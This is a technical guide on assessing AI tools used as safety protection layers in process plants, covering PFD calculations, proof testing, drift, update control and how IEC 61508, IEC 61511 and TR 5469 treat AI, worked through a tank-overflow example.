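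The most relevant example for a plant buying a tool already in use elsewhere comes from self-driving cars. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a record from one setting counts in another. In its numerical example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting replace about 120 in the new one. The example assumes that the assessor starts with 80% confidence in the system and that adverse scenarios are less common in the new setting (9%) than in the old (14%). A plant with harsher conditions than the vendor's other customers could not assume the same ratio of about eight to one.

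All of this requires accurate records of failures. If a site is unsure what kind of failures occurred, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends calculating the confidence for each possibility and using the lowest. For the tank, an overflow warning that nobody can find in the log should therefore count as a miss.

### What field tests have found

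Engineers can test AI leak detection on real physical events by releasing a known amount of gas. Wang, Tchapmi and colleagues (2020), in *Machine vision for natural gas methane emissions detection using an infrared camera*, filmed controlled methane releases and trained a neural network to recognise the plumes. At distances of about 5 to 10 metres, its accuracy was above 94% for all leak sizes. At about 13 to 16 metres, accuracy fell rapidly, although it was still above 95% for leaks of more than 950 grams an hour.

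A vendor could truthfully describe this as 95% accuracy, but accuracy would be much lower at a site with a small leak and a camera 15 metres away. The figure is also the share of video frames classified correctly, including frames without gas. As with Pai's runway signs, an analyst would need the proportion of separate leaks that the system failed to detect within the time allowed.

The best-known case of a warning model doing worse under outside validation comes from medicine. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, sold a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had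 reported.

At the alert threshold in the study, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. If the model were a protection layer, its detection step alone would have a PFD of 0.67 and a credit of 1.5. It still alerted on 18% of all patients. Only 183 of the patients it identified had not received antibiotics in time, so it added little to what clinicians were already doing.

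Epic later revised the model. STAT, a medical news outlet, reported in 2022 that the company had changed the model's definition of when sepsis begins and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 results describe an older version and should not be used to judge the current one.

A later study from the same university, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), found an AUROC of 0.87 when it included predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when it included only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Some of the apparent skill came from data recorded once the illness was evident. A tank model could score too well for the same reason if its test data include the minutes after the high-level alarm, when the operators have begun to close valves.

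### How fire and gas detection handles coverage

Engineers already have a method for assessing detectors that work well but cannot detect every event. A highly reliable gas detector may still miss a leak because the wind carries the gas away from it. ISA's technical report TR84.00.07, on the effectiveness of fire and gas systems, therefore treats detector coverage separately from equipment reliability. Coverage can be the proportion of an area in which the detectors would respond to a fire or leak of a given size, or the proportion of likely release scenarios that they would detect.

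The system succeeds only if a detector is in the right place, the equipment works, and the response limits the harm:

effectiveness = coverage × equipment availability × effectiveness of the response

Suppose coverage is 85%, the equipment has a PFD of 0.01, and the response succeeds 95% of the time. The effectiveness is 0.85 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.80, so the system fails on about one release in five and has a credit of 5. Replacing the equipment with a version that has a PFD of 0.001 raises the effectiveness by less than one percentage point.

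The credit cannot exceed 1/(1 − coverage). Coverage of 80% limits it to 5, and a credit of 10 requires at least 90% coverage even if everything else works perfectly. A SIL certificate for the detector does not raise this limit, because it applies to the equipment and not its position. Even a successful response may only reduce the harm, since the gas has already escaped. Analysts therefore often use an event tree, which gives separate frequencies for releases that the system controls and those it does not.

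An AI camera that looks for gas or flames has the same kind of physical coverage, with blind spots behind pipes and tanks. For a model that reads plant data, coverage is the proportion of real demands whose causes it can recognise. The site can estimate this by listing the initiating events from its hazard study, with their frequencies, and marking those the vendor has shown the model can detect in time. If the marked events account for 85% of the expected demands, the analyst should limit the tool's credit to 1/0.15, or about 6.7, until tests show that it also detects the others.

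## Plan proof tests and keep the credit valid after changes

Trials show how well an AI tool works when they are run. The site then relies on the tool for years, while sensors fail, staff replace equipment and the vendor sends updates. Proof tests are meant to find failures that would otherwise stay hidden until a demand, and the time between tests partly determines the probability of failure on demand (PFD). Proof testing works well for the tool's sensors, wiring and valve, but not for its model.

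### Calculate PFD from the test interval

Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing*, start with a device that works at the time of a test. If hidden failures occur at a constant rate of λ a year, the probability that the device has failed t years later is:

1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

The approximation is good while λt is below 0.1. If T is the interval between tests, the probability rises in a nearly straight line from zero to λT, and the next test and repair return it to zero. A demand can arrive at any time in the interval, so the PFD is the average over the interval:

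average PFD = (1/T) × ∫ λt dt, from 0 to T = λT/2

With λ = 0.02 a year and a test every year, the average PFD is 0.01. Just before each test it is 0.02.

In Green and Bell's example, a safety function has 1.6 hidden dangerous failures per million hours. Its PFD is 0.007 with yearly tests, which is within SIL 2. With tests every two years, the PFD doubles to 0.014 and the same equipment is only SIL 1.

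The formula assumes a complete test. In Rausand and Lundteigen's *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, a test is complete when its conditions match a real demand, it reveals every hidden failure and causes no new ones, and repairs leave the equipment as good as new. Real tests often fall short. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* notes that a site cannot test some components, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, without destroying them, and cannot test others in the usual way while the plant is running.

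Suppose a test reveals only a fraction C of the hidden failures, known as the proof test coverage. The others stay hidden until a full test or a replacement after L years, so the formula needs a second term:

average PFD = CλT/2 + (1 − C)λL/2

With λ = 0.02 a year, T = 1 year, C = 0.6 and L = 10 years, the two terms are 0.006 and 0.04, which gives a PFD of 0.046. A complete yearly test would give 0.01, so the incomplete test reduces the credit from 100 to about 22. Most of the PFD comes from failures that the yearly test does not reveal, so running the same test more often would hardly reduce it.

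| Test plan | Average PFD |
|---|---|
| Yearly test with 60% coverage, full test every ten years | 0.046 |
| Same, but with the partial test every month | 0.041 |
| Same, but with the full test every five years | 0.026 |
| Same, but with 90% coverage in the yearly test | 0.019 |
| Complete test every year | 0.010 |

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives a similar result for an illustrative shutoff valve. With only a full test every four years, the valve has a PFD of 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months reduces this to 0.015. Even hourly partial tests could not reduce it below 0.014.

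HSE also suggests checking that the demand rate multiplied by the longest test interval is far below 1. At the tank, the control loop fails 0.1 times a year, so a ten-year interval gives a product of 1. The site should then expect about one loop failure before the full test, and might discover a hidden fault only when the tank overflows.

To estimate the coverage C, Rausand and Lundteigen list the ways the equipment can fail, multiply each one's share of the hidden failures by the chance that the test reveals it, and add the results. For the valve in HSE's example, this gives a coverage of 56%. According to Valve Magazine (2017), even a test that fully closes a valve is typically only about 70% effective, because it does not show whether the closed valve leaks.

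### Why testing more often does not reduce a model's misses

A model that cannot recognise a jammed valve will miss every overflow caused by one until someone changes the model. This is a systematic failure, present from the start, so a failure rate and a test interval do not describe it.

SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, uses a method that can represent this. SINTEF's *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (2010) adds a fixed probability to the PFD for failures that a proof test cannot reveal. One example is a gas detector with a special port for test gas. The detector responds to the test gas even if its main inlet is blocked. For an AI layer, the equivalent formula is:

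total PFD ≈ m + λT/2

Here m is the share of real demands that the model misses, and λ is the rate of hidden failures in the hardware. Suppose the tank site buys a version of the tool that has its own level transmitter and automatically closes its own inlet valve. If m is 0.05 and λ is 0.02 a year, complete yearly tests give a total PFD of 0.06. Monthly tests reduce it to 0.051. Hardware testing cannot reduce it below 0.05, so the credit cannot exceed 20. If the hardware tests are incomplete, the longer formula above replaces the second term.

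The miss probability can still change while the model stays the same. If the plant starts to have more faults of a kind that the model cannot recognise, m will rise. As a simple illustration, suppose m starts at m₀ and grows by d a year, and that every R years the site re-validates the tool and restores its original performance. The average is then:

average miss probability = m₀ + dR/2

With m₀ = 0.05 and d = 0.02, the average is 0.06 if the site re-validates every year and 0.1 if it does so every five years. Re-validation reduces only the growth, and only if the site corrects what it finds. Unlike valve failure rates, d has no accepted handbook value, so a site has to look for drift in its own data.

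A small yearly replay of test cases is a weak way to detect a rise in the tool's miss probability. Suppose the site replays 20 independent fault cases and allows one miss. A tool whose miss probability has risen from 5% to 15% would pass 18% of the time, while a tool still at 5% would fail 26% of the time. The yearly test can find broken connections and large changes in performance, but re-establishing the PFD takes as many trials as the original claim did.

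### A proof test for an AI tool

A real overflow would be the most complete test of the tank tool, but the site cannot run one, so it has to test the layer in overlapping steps.

| Step | What it reveals | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the model version, threshold, inputs and any bypasses | Changes that nobody documented | Whether this version works |
| 2. Change the level at the transmitter and follow the value to the model | Failed transmitter, closed root valve, wrong tag or units | Faults that appear only in conditions the test does not create |
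| 3. Freeze, delay and disconnect the data | A tool that keeps running on old data without a warning | Values that are wrong but plausible |
| 4. Replay fault cases that the vendor has not seen | Kinds of fault that the model misses | Kinds of fault missing from the test set; faults in the live connection |
| 5. Inject the signals of an overflow into the running system | Wrong settings, slow servers, late alerts | Whether a real overflow would produce these signals |
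| 6. Check the alert on the normal screen, or the trip signal | Muted alert, wrong priority, broken output | Whether the operator or valve responds |
| 7. Close the valve, with an operator drill if a person has to act | Stuck valve, late or wrong response | Leakage, or failure at full flow and pressure |
| 8. Remove the test signals, restore the settings and record them | Injected values or bypasses left in place | Changes made after the test |

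In step 2, coverage depends on where the test signal enters. SINTEF gives the example of a technician who applies pressure directly to a pressure transmitter's diaphragm instead of raising the pressure in the vessel. This tests the transmitter but not its connection to the process. The site could fill the tank to a safe level under supervision and compare the transmitter's reading with a manual measurement. The engineer should then follow that reading through each system to the model's input, because a historian that rounds or averages values may delay or hide a rapid rise.

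Step 3 should test a frozen signal as well as an unplugged cable. Green and Bell require a proof test procedure to check the safe response to a lost signal, but an AI tool may instead receive a frozen reading with a new timestamp every minute. A constant level is normal when nobody is filling the tank, so an alarm for unchanged values would give many false alerts. The tester should freeze the level reading while the flow meter shows liquid entering. The tool should then report a fault within a time the site has set in advance, or close the valve.

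For step 4, the site needs two sets of cases. The first is a fixed reference set, which the site replays at every test. An unchanged model should give the same outputs each time, so a difference means that someone has altered the model, its settings or the way the system prepares its data. Repeating the test and getting identical outputs does not add evidence about the miss rate. To get that evidence, the site needs a second set, made up of new cases, which it should keep from the vendor until the test is over.

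Simulated cases are only as reliable as the simulator. TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, advises engineers to check simulators against physical tests, which also include effects that are hard to simulate, such as hardware delays. Under Green and Bell's rule for faulty test instruments, if a calibration shows that an instrument was wrong, the site rechecks the equipment it was used on since the last successful check. It makes sense to apply the same rule to simulators. If engineers discover that a simulator never reproduced a sticking transmitter correctly, the site should repeat the replays that relied on it.

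Step 5 repeats some of the same faults through the live system, because an offline replay may succeed even when the installed tool reads the wrong tank's level or uses last year's threshold. The injected signals must not start a real shutdown by accident, and other protection must cover the tank while the tool responds to the test.

The last part of the layer is hardware, and tests can miss its faults. SINTEF describes a valve that closes in routine tests but lacks the force to close against the higher pressure of a real demand. If a person closes the valve, the drill should begin with the alert on the normal screen, for the reasons given in the earlier section on human response. A second person also needs to check that the system has been restored after the test, because a forgotten test signal could stop the tool from detecting real problems until the next test.

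Green and Bell recommend that a senior, competent person carry out the procedure before it is adopted and correct any step that does not work in practice. For each test, they recommend recording who did it, the date, the test equipment, the condition of the function before and after, the result, and any repairs. For every fault, the record should also state whether the function would have worked on a real demand.

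The site should compare each proof test result with previous ones. If the tank tool warned 12 minutes before the simulated overflow two years ago, 10 minutes last year and 8 minutes this year, it is getting worse even if it passed every test. Green and Bell would generally replace the failure rate (λ) in the calculation only if the observed rate is worse. They calculate the observed rate directly if there are more than ten failures and use a statistical bound if there are fewer. One tank tool will probably never produce ten hardware failures, so a few tests without a failure do not justify a lower λ.

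### What ends a credit between tests

A proof test applies to the installation that the site tested. The changes below can invalidate the result the next day.

| Change | Trigger for re-validation | Record an auditor should find |
|---|---|---|
| Process | New product, pump, filling rate or operating level | Approval that names the AI tool, and replays under the new conditions |
| Sensor replacement | New type, range, location or scaling | Calibration sheets and a comparison of the model's inputs before and after |
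| Drift in data | Inputs outside agreed limits, or conditions that the tests did not include | Drift log with the limits, dates and decisions |
| Retraining | Every new model | Model version, training data and results for all old and new cases |
| Supplier update | Any change to the model, its software or the systems that supply its data | Release note, file fingerprint and results for the reference set |
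| Threshold | Any change, even a temporary one | Old and new values, reason, approver, new miss rate and warning time |
| Bypass | Any bypass that exceeds its time limit or ends without a check | Start, end, reason, approver and substitute protection |
| Unauthorised access | Unexplained login, file change or altered data | Incident report, access review, fingerprint check and new test results |

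The amount of re-validation should depend on the change. After a server security update that leaves the model file unchanged, the site can rerun the reference set and repeat the live injection test. If the results agree with the previous ones, the earlier evidence about the miss rate still largely applies. A new model, threshold or filling rate can change the miss rate, so the site needs new trials.

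Until they are complete, the analyst should set the tool's credit to 1. The tank's calculated overflow frequency then returns to 0.001 a year, ten times the limit. SINTEF notes that sites often add temporary protection when a component is out of service, or shut down production if the component is critical. The tank site could stop deliveries, or post someone at the tank who has no other task and can stop the flow.

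Planned downtime also counts toward the PFD. If updates and repairs take the tool offline for two weeks a year while the tank stays in use without substitute protection, they add 14/365, or about 0.038. Adding the 0.06 for the model and hardware brings the total to 0.098, just under the limit of 0.1 for a credit of 10.

### Detect drift before a demand does

TR 5469 distinguishes two kinds of drift. In data drift, the inputs no longer resemble the training data, for example because the season has changed or a replacement sensor has a different bias voltage. A technician might regard the new sensor as an identical spare, and it might pass calibration, even though the model now receives slightly different values from those it was trained on.

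In concept drift, the correct answer changes even though the inputs may look the same. The example in TR 5469 is a model that estimates how close a worker may safely stand to a machine. If the machine runs faster, the old distance is no longer safe, although the distance sensor gives the same readings. A larger pump could have the same effect at the tank. A level of 92% that used to leave 40 minutes before an overflow might then leave 20.

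Monitoring the inputs can reveal the new sensor but may miss the new pump. Limits on the inputs also have to cover combinations. For example, a level of 93% and an outflow of zero may each be normal but rarely occur together. TR 5469 warns that when a model has many inputs, simple limits on them are unlikely to find gaps in the training data. It also warns against relying on the model's confidence scores, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

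Some methods detect drift from a rise in the model's errors. They suit cases where each prediction can soon be checked. The tank has a real demand about once in ten years, so a rising miss rate could go unnoticed for decades. The site can gather evidence sooner from harmless events, such as a controlled fill in which the tool should predict when the level will reach 85%. These events test whether the model still predicts normal filling correctly, but not whether it can detect a jammed valve.

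The concept drift caused by the new pump is easier to prevent through management of change. The form for approving a new pump should include a question about whether any AI tool relies on the old filling rate. The engineers who change the plant, as well as those who maintain the model, therefore need access to the list of assumptions behind the tool's credit.

### Control retraining, updates and access

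A retrained model needs retesting on more than the fault that the retraining targeted, whereas engineers can often repair one part of a conventional safety function and retest mainly that part. According to TR 5469, training data added to reduce one risk can also affect how the model handles other risks. If the vendor retrains the tank model to recognise jammed valves, the site must also retest it on stuck transmitters and every other fault the credit covers.

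The site should install updates only after this test, and keep the previous version so that it can restore it if needed. TR 5469 recommends planning the update procedure from the earliest stages of design, including how to choose a safe time and how to detect a failed update. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor could replace it without any change at the site. The contract should therefore require notice and let the site refuse a new version until the site has completed the tests. If the vendor cannot offer these terms, the site has no stable system to which it can assign a PFD.

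A cryptographic hash, or file fingerprint, is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the code, so comparing hashes shows whether the installed model is the tested one. The thresholds, tag list and data-processing code need hashes too, because changing any of them can alter the tool's output. HSE's *Discipline guidance* tells inspectors to check that a site uniquely identifies every part of a safety system and keeps unauthorised items out of service. For an AI tool, those items include software files as well as spare parts.

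Access controls must also protect the data. Ordinary security standards deal with attacks that break the software, but TR 5469 considers them insufficient against attacks that make a working model give the wrong answer. An intruder who can write to the historian could hide a rising level without touching the model file, so the file's fingerprint would still match. Someone who can alter the training records could plant an error that appears only after the next retraining. The site should therefore limit who can change live data, stored data, thresholds and model files, log their changes, and prevent anyone from approving their own.

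### Audit whether the maintenance happens

Sites often neglect much simpler protection layers. Bridges and colleagues say maintaining protection layers has been a "huge problem" for more than 20 years of LOPA, because sites take a PFD from a handbook without doing the work needed to achieve it. The clearest example is the isolation valves that staff wrongly left closed beside relief valves. A site that wants more than a credit of 10 for such a relief valve can either commission an independent audit, which must show an error rate below 0.5%, or fit each isolation valve with a position switch that prevents the plant from starting unless the valve is open.

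A similar interlock could let the transfer pump start only if the AI tool is running the approved version, its data are current and nobody has bypassed it. This would be more reliable than having operators check the tool by procedure. However, the interlock would need its own tests and would not detect a model that runs normally but misses the fault.

Maintenance intervals can also be too long even when a site follows the applicable code. Bridges and Casarez allow a PFD of 0.01 for a relief valve in clean service if the site tests it at least every four years. Some codes permit five years, but Bridges and Casarez say industry data do not support 0.01 beyond four. In another of their examples, two check valves in a pipe receive no credit because nobody inspects or maintains them.

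Sites should also investigate failures found during tests. Bridges and colleagues count any protection layer found in a failed state as a near miss. They expect sites to report 20 to 100 near misses for every accident with a loss, but estimate that sites actually report about 2. If a test finds that the tank tool has been reading a frozen value for four months, the site needs to repair the connection, find out why nobody noticed, and check whether its other tools have the same fault.

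If a credited AI warning depends on an operator's response, it needs the same controls as other critical alarms, even if it appears in a separate application. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* explains that alarms credited against major accidents, known in good practice as "highly managed alarms", need more administration and documentation than general alarms.

In their audits, Bridges and Casarez choose at least three severe scenarios from each hazard study, with about five causes and ten safeguards in total, and look for the test or drill records for each cause and safeguard. The causes matter as much as the safeguards because a more frequent initiating event raises the risk, just as a failing layer does. If a site claims that AI condition monitoring prevents control loop failures, the auditor should therefore ask for the loop's failure history and records of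 completed repairs.

The first audit typically takes place after one year, and later ones every five years. Five years is too long for software that a vendor updates several times a year, so a yearly audit would be more suitable for an AI tool. The auditor can start at the running system by reading the model's fingerprint, finding the same fingerprint in the latest test record, and checking that the threshold and inputs match. The auditor can then choose one update and one bypass from the server logs and ask for the approval, the test results and the substitute protection. These logs can reveal changes that never reached the site's paperwork.

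## Decide whether certification is needed and which standards allow for AI

Suppose the vendor of the tank tool now offers a version with a SIL 2 certificate and suggests that the site claim a credit of 100 for it. Even a genuine certificate covers only a component, but the analyst needs a number for the whole layer in one accident scenario. Whether the site needs a certificate depends on how much credit it wants and which other layers it has already counted.

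### Component, function and credit

| Claim | Who makes it | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component has a certificate | A certification body, usually at the manufacturer's request | One device or program, under the conditions in its manual | The rest of the chain, and whether the device suits this hazard |
| The function complies with IEC 61511 | The site, with an independent assessor | One safety instrumented function (SIF), from sensor to valve and from design to maintenance | Whether it can stop every scenario in which an analyst lists it |
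| The layer earns a credit in LOPA | The analyst | One layer in one scenario | Any other scenario |

IEC writes the standards but leaves certification to independent bodies, as stated in its *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the software part of the next IEC 61508. The scope of the draft's general part, which BSI, the British standards body, published for comment as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, allows a manufacturer to apply the standard to one part of a safety function. According to a note, however, this does not give the part a final SIL. A careful manufacturer therefore describes a device as, for example, suitable for functions up to SIL 2.

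A safety function built from certified parts can still miss its target. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a chapter for university students, uses the example of a pressure trip that has to reach SIL 2. Besides calculating the PFD, the designer has to check a table that limits the SIL a single device can reach without redundancy. The limit depends on how well engineers understand the device's failures and on the share of those failures that are safe or revealed by diagnostics. The logic unit and the valve each pass on their own, but the transmitter has a share of 85% and reaches only SIL 1, so the function needs two transmitters.

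The same table shows why a hardware rating can mislead when the device runs an AI model. Lundteigen puts most controllers in the stricter of the table's two categories because nobody can list every way complex software might fail. An AI computer belongs there too. If 95% of its hardware failures are safe or revealed, one computer is acceptable up to SIL 2 and two in parallel up to SIL 3. But a second computer running a copy of the same model raises the hardware rating without catching any more overflows.

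The PFD calculation can also leave out the overflows that the model misses. Suppose the tank function has a transmitter with a PFD of 0.002, an AI computer with 0.001 and a valve with 0.005, all from certificates. The total is 0.008, which is within SIL 2 and suggests a credit of 125. If the model misses 5% of real overflows, that adds 0.05, so the total rises to 0.058 and the credit falls to 17.

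Analysts normally leave out such a term for conventional software. The introduction to the IEC draft states that engineers generally cannot quantify the probability of systematic failures, and it lets them treat the target for a safety function as achieved if they have met every requirement in the standard. According to Lundteigen, those requirements are meant to keep systematic failures negligible compared with the SIL. A measured miss rate of 5% is not negligible compared with a PFD of 0.008, so the analyst has to add it, whatever the certificate covers.

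### When a credit brings in IEC 61511

A credit above 10 brings in IEC 61511, whose lowest band, SIL 1, starts at the same point.

| What the site wants from the tool | What it needs |
|---|---|
| No credit | No SIL certificate, but a check that the tool cannot weaken other layers |
| Credit of up to 10, within the limits on control-system layers | Evidence of independence, PFD, testing and maintenance; no SIL certificate |
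| Credit above 10, or a layer beyond those limits | A complete function that complies with IEC 61511 |

The tank site needs a factor of only 10, but the AI tool still has to be a separate function that complies with IEC 61511 if the existing high-level alarm is already credited as the one control-system layer allowed in this scenario. Compliance would let the site count the tool as another layer, but it usually wouldn't increase the credit, because LOPA analysts commonly credit a SIL 1 function with only 10.

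Compliance takes much more work than buying a certified part. The site has to write a safety requirements specification, which Lundteigen describes as the single reference for everything the function must do. It includes the trip points, response time, safe state, test interval and rules for bypasses. An independent team then reviews the work in a functional safety assessment. One assessment is mandatory before start-up, and others follow at regular intervals, for example every five years.

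One item in the specification is the relationship between the function's inputs and outputs, including the logic and any mathematics, which is awkward to state for AI. For a conventional trip, one line is enough, such as "close the inlet valve when the level reaches 95%". For a trained model, the site can specify the result it wants, such as a trip at least ten minutes before an overflow, but the relationship between inputs and outputs consists of thousands or billions of learned numbers.

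### How software earns systematic capability

Systematic capability (SC) is IEC 61508's measure of confidence that a component is sufficiently free of systematic faults. It runs from SC 1 to SC 4 and grades how engineers specified, built and checked the component. A component with SC 2 may serve in functions up to SIL 2 if the user follows its manual. Systematic capability is not a failure rate, and an analyst cannot convert it into a PFD.

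For software, the grade depends on a chain of documents and tests. Lundteigen gives the example of a requirement that a reactor must trip on high pressure. Engineers first decide which input module reads the pressure and which controller runs the logic. They then specify the exact transmitter, card and channel, and write the code. Testing follows the same steps in reverse, comparing the results at each step with a written specification. At higher SILs the standard recommends stricter techniques, such as automatic checks of the source code from SIL 3.

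A reviewer can trace a conventional trip point from the hazard study to one line of code. A trained model has no such link between specification and code, because its behavior depends on its parameters. The code that runs the model can be free of errors and would be nearly the same for any other model, and no line in it corresponds to "a jammed valve while the tank is filling". Engineers can still test the finished model against the original requirement, but nobody wrote a detailed design to test it against.

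A vendor might therefore hold a legitimate SC 2 certificate for the software library that runs the model, while the model itself has no grade. TR 5469 recognises this split. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition gives the C++ libraries under a neural network as an example of something engineers can review in the ordinary way, whereas they probably can't review the deep learning model that way.

### Evidence from prior use

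IEC 61511 accepts components that are either built to IEC 61508 or justified by prior use. Prior use is a user's documented assessment that a device is suitable, based on experience with it in a similar environment. Plants take this route mainly for transmitters and valves they have used for years.

IEC 61508 has a related option for hardware, called Route 2H, which allows simpler designs if the manufacturer has extensive field data. Experts have not agreed on how much data is enough. Lundteigen reports that exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, suggests 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications, which would take 3.4 years with 1,000 devices in service. The data must come from similar devices in similar conditions, and the calculation must allow for uncertainty in the failure rate, for example by using a 90% confidence limit. The manufacturer also depends on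 its customers to record failures properly. Lundteigen warns that a hardware or software upgrade can invalidate the data.

That warning is the main obstacle for an AI tool with frequent updates. Suppose 1,000 similar tanks use the tool and the vendor releases a new model every three months. Each version collects about 2.2 million operating hours before the next one replaces it, which is 7% of exida's figure. Operating hours are also the wrong unit for measuring a model's misses, because nothing goes wrong in nearly all of those hours. At 0.1 demands a year per tank, the 1,000 tanks produce only 25 real demands in three months, fewer than the 29 needed to support a claim that the miss probability is below 0.1.

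If the vendor released one model a year, each version would receive about 100 demands. If it missed none of them, that record would support a miss probability below about 0.03. For a tool with many similar users, releasing updates less often may therefore increase the credit more than improving the model would.

A model that keeps learning in service never builds up a track record. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 explains that such learning undermines earlier verification, because the function gradually moves away from the behaviour engineers tested.

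The new edition of IEC 61508 revises the annex on "proven in use", which covers field evidence. The IEC summary of changes lists new wording, explanations and examples. A vendor that relies on this annex should state which edition it used.

### The three technology classes in TR 5469

TR 5469 defines its technology classes as follows:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the technology with existing functional safety standards.
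- Class II: existing standards do not fully cover it, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that make up the difference.
- Class III: existing standards do not cover it, and engineers know of no methods that would make up the difference.

Table 1 of TR 5469 combines these classes with the usage levels, which depend on the tool's place in or around the safety function. Many of its cells are alike, so the table reduces to two rows.

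| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C: in the safety function, in its development, or able to affect it indirectly | Apply existing safety standards | Apply a suitable set of requirements | No adequate methods known |
| D: unable to affect the safety function | Apply existing safety standards | Apply existing safety standards | Apply existing safety standards |

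For class II, the developer has to combine the risk reduction principles of existing standards with the AI measures discussed elsewhere in TR 5469, because the class II cells do not list the required measures in full. The AI measures cover topics such as transparency, changes in the environment, testing, monitoring and the design of backup functions. The required set may also differ by usage level. For example, a model that closes the inlet valve needs stronger evidence than one that checks a sensor for the trip.

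The class III cells reflect the position in 2024, when ISO and IEC published the report. A technology could move to class II if researchers develop adequate methods. Until someone can name those methods, a tool stays in class III even if it scores well in tests.

Footnotes to the table limit levels A1 to C to offline learning. This rules out a tank tool that adjusts itself to each day's data, even if a simpler version of the same model would be in class II.

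TR 5469 presents the table as an example of a classification scheme. A developer can use it to organise a safety argument, but it contains no requirements that a certification body could certify a product against.

### Where three kinds of AI belong

The classifications below apply the definitions to three versions of the tank tool. An assessor could classify these versions differently, because the class depends on how the product works and which methods the assessor accepts.

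An expert system with fixed rules would normally be in class I. For example, a rule might sound the alarm if the inlet valve should be closed, the flow meter reads more than zero and the level is above 90%. Engineers can trace the rule to a hazard, review it and test both sides of each limit. For safety purposes this is ordinary logic, even if a vendor markets it as AI. If the system had thousands of rules that overrode one another, or limits learned from data, engineers might no longer be able to review it in full, and it would then be closer to class II.

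A small, fixed neural network is a reasonable candidate for class II. Suppose its only inputs are level, inflow and outflow. If engineers divide each range into 200 steps, a computer can test all 8 million combinations. Engineers can also calculate how much the output could change between neighbouring points, and reject the model if it could miss a dangerous state between them. A conventional check comparing inflow with outflow could catch implausible results. These methods go beyond the usual software rules, but they give an assessor specific evidence to examine.

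A network's size matters more to its classification than the label "neural network". If the network read ten signals once a minute over the past hour, it would have 600 inputs, and testing could cover only a tiny part of the possible combinations. Engineers would have to argue from samples, with the difficulties of independence and representativeness described earlier, and some assessors might put the tool in class III.

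A large language model belongs in class III for any task that can affect the safety function. It accepts almost any text, so nobody can list all its possible inputs. The site usually does not know what data the model was trained on, and a small change in a prompt can change the answer. Running a frozen copy on the site's own computer would prevent unannounced updates but would not solve the other problems.

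Most advisory tools are at usage level C. For a class III control-room assistant at this level, Table 1 lists no adequate set of methods, even though the assistant never operates a valve. The site can still use a language model to search manuals or summarise shift logs if it keeps the model from influencing how operators respond to an upset, but it should not present the assistant as a way of reducing risk.

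Table 1 also leaves class III empty for tools used only in development. This may seem too strict for a language model that drafts trip logic, because the result is ordinary code that engineers can review and test. The next edition of IEC 61508 has new rules for development tools that may help. An IEC draft of the definitions part distinguishes direct verification, where checking a tool's output depends on no other software tool, from indirect verification, where it does. An engineer who reads the drafted logic line by line is doing direct verification. If a second AI model checks the logic instead, the verification is indirect, and both models could miss the same error.

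### From the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 to the third

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 hardly mentions AI. A table of design techniques in its software part includes AI that corrects faults while a system is running. The table gives no recommendation for this technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. Under the standard, a developer who uses a technique marked this way should justify the choice. The entry does not cover a neural network that detects overflows.

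Lundteigen nevertheless concludes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. The argument rests on four properties that the standard expects of safety software:

- A correct specification: for a trained model, the data imply the specification and nobody states it in full.
- Freedom from design faults: engineers cannot review a model's behaviour as they would review code.
- Simplicity: a trained model is often neither transparent nor easy to explain.
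- Predictable behaviour: a model may do something unexpected if its training data were incomplete or its performance has declined.

These objections are serious for a large model, but they don't amount to a ban on all AI, because an expert system with fixed rules can have all four properties. A small network with three inputs can be predictable if engineers have tested its whole input range, though it is still hard to explain. "Does not permit" is therefore a better description of what most learned models can achieve under the 2010 edition than of the edition's text.

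The third edition addresses AI explicitly, using "software technology classes" that correspond to those in TR 5469. IEC circulated the main drafts for a vote in February 2025. The general and software parts differ in which classes they cover.

| | Part 1, general requirements | Part 3, software |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | Covered | Covered |
| Class II | Covered in combination with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Covered; a note refers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 |
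| Class III | Not among the classes covered | Covered, with the same note |
| Definitions cited from Part 4 | 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 | 3.2.14 to 3.2.16 |

The scope clause of the software part, in the version from BSI, is weak evidence that the new standard accepts class III, though a vendor could quote it as proof. Under that clause, engineers are to use the software part only together with the general part, which omits class III and attaches a condition to class II. According to the IEC draft, the software part covers AI only by referring to outside guidance. It therefore contains no technique for showing that a class III model is safe.

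The mismatch may be an editing error. The two parts give different clause numbers for the same definitions, and the numbers in the general part appear to be wrong. In the IEC draft, clause 3.2.17 defines direct verification of software tools, not a class of AI. An assessor should compare the two scope clauses in the published edition before relying on either.

Two other details could mislead a buyer. A note in the general part from BSI allows SILs to apply to the hardware that runs an algorithm of any class, including class III. A vendor could truthfully advertise a language model on "SIL 2 hardware" even if nobody has assessed the model. The software part has an annex called "Data Driven Systems", but its headings concern configurable parameters, such as a trip point that an engineer enters, and the tools that set them, not models that learn from data.

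### What is published and what is still a draft

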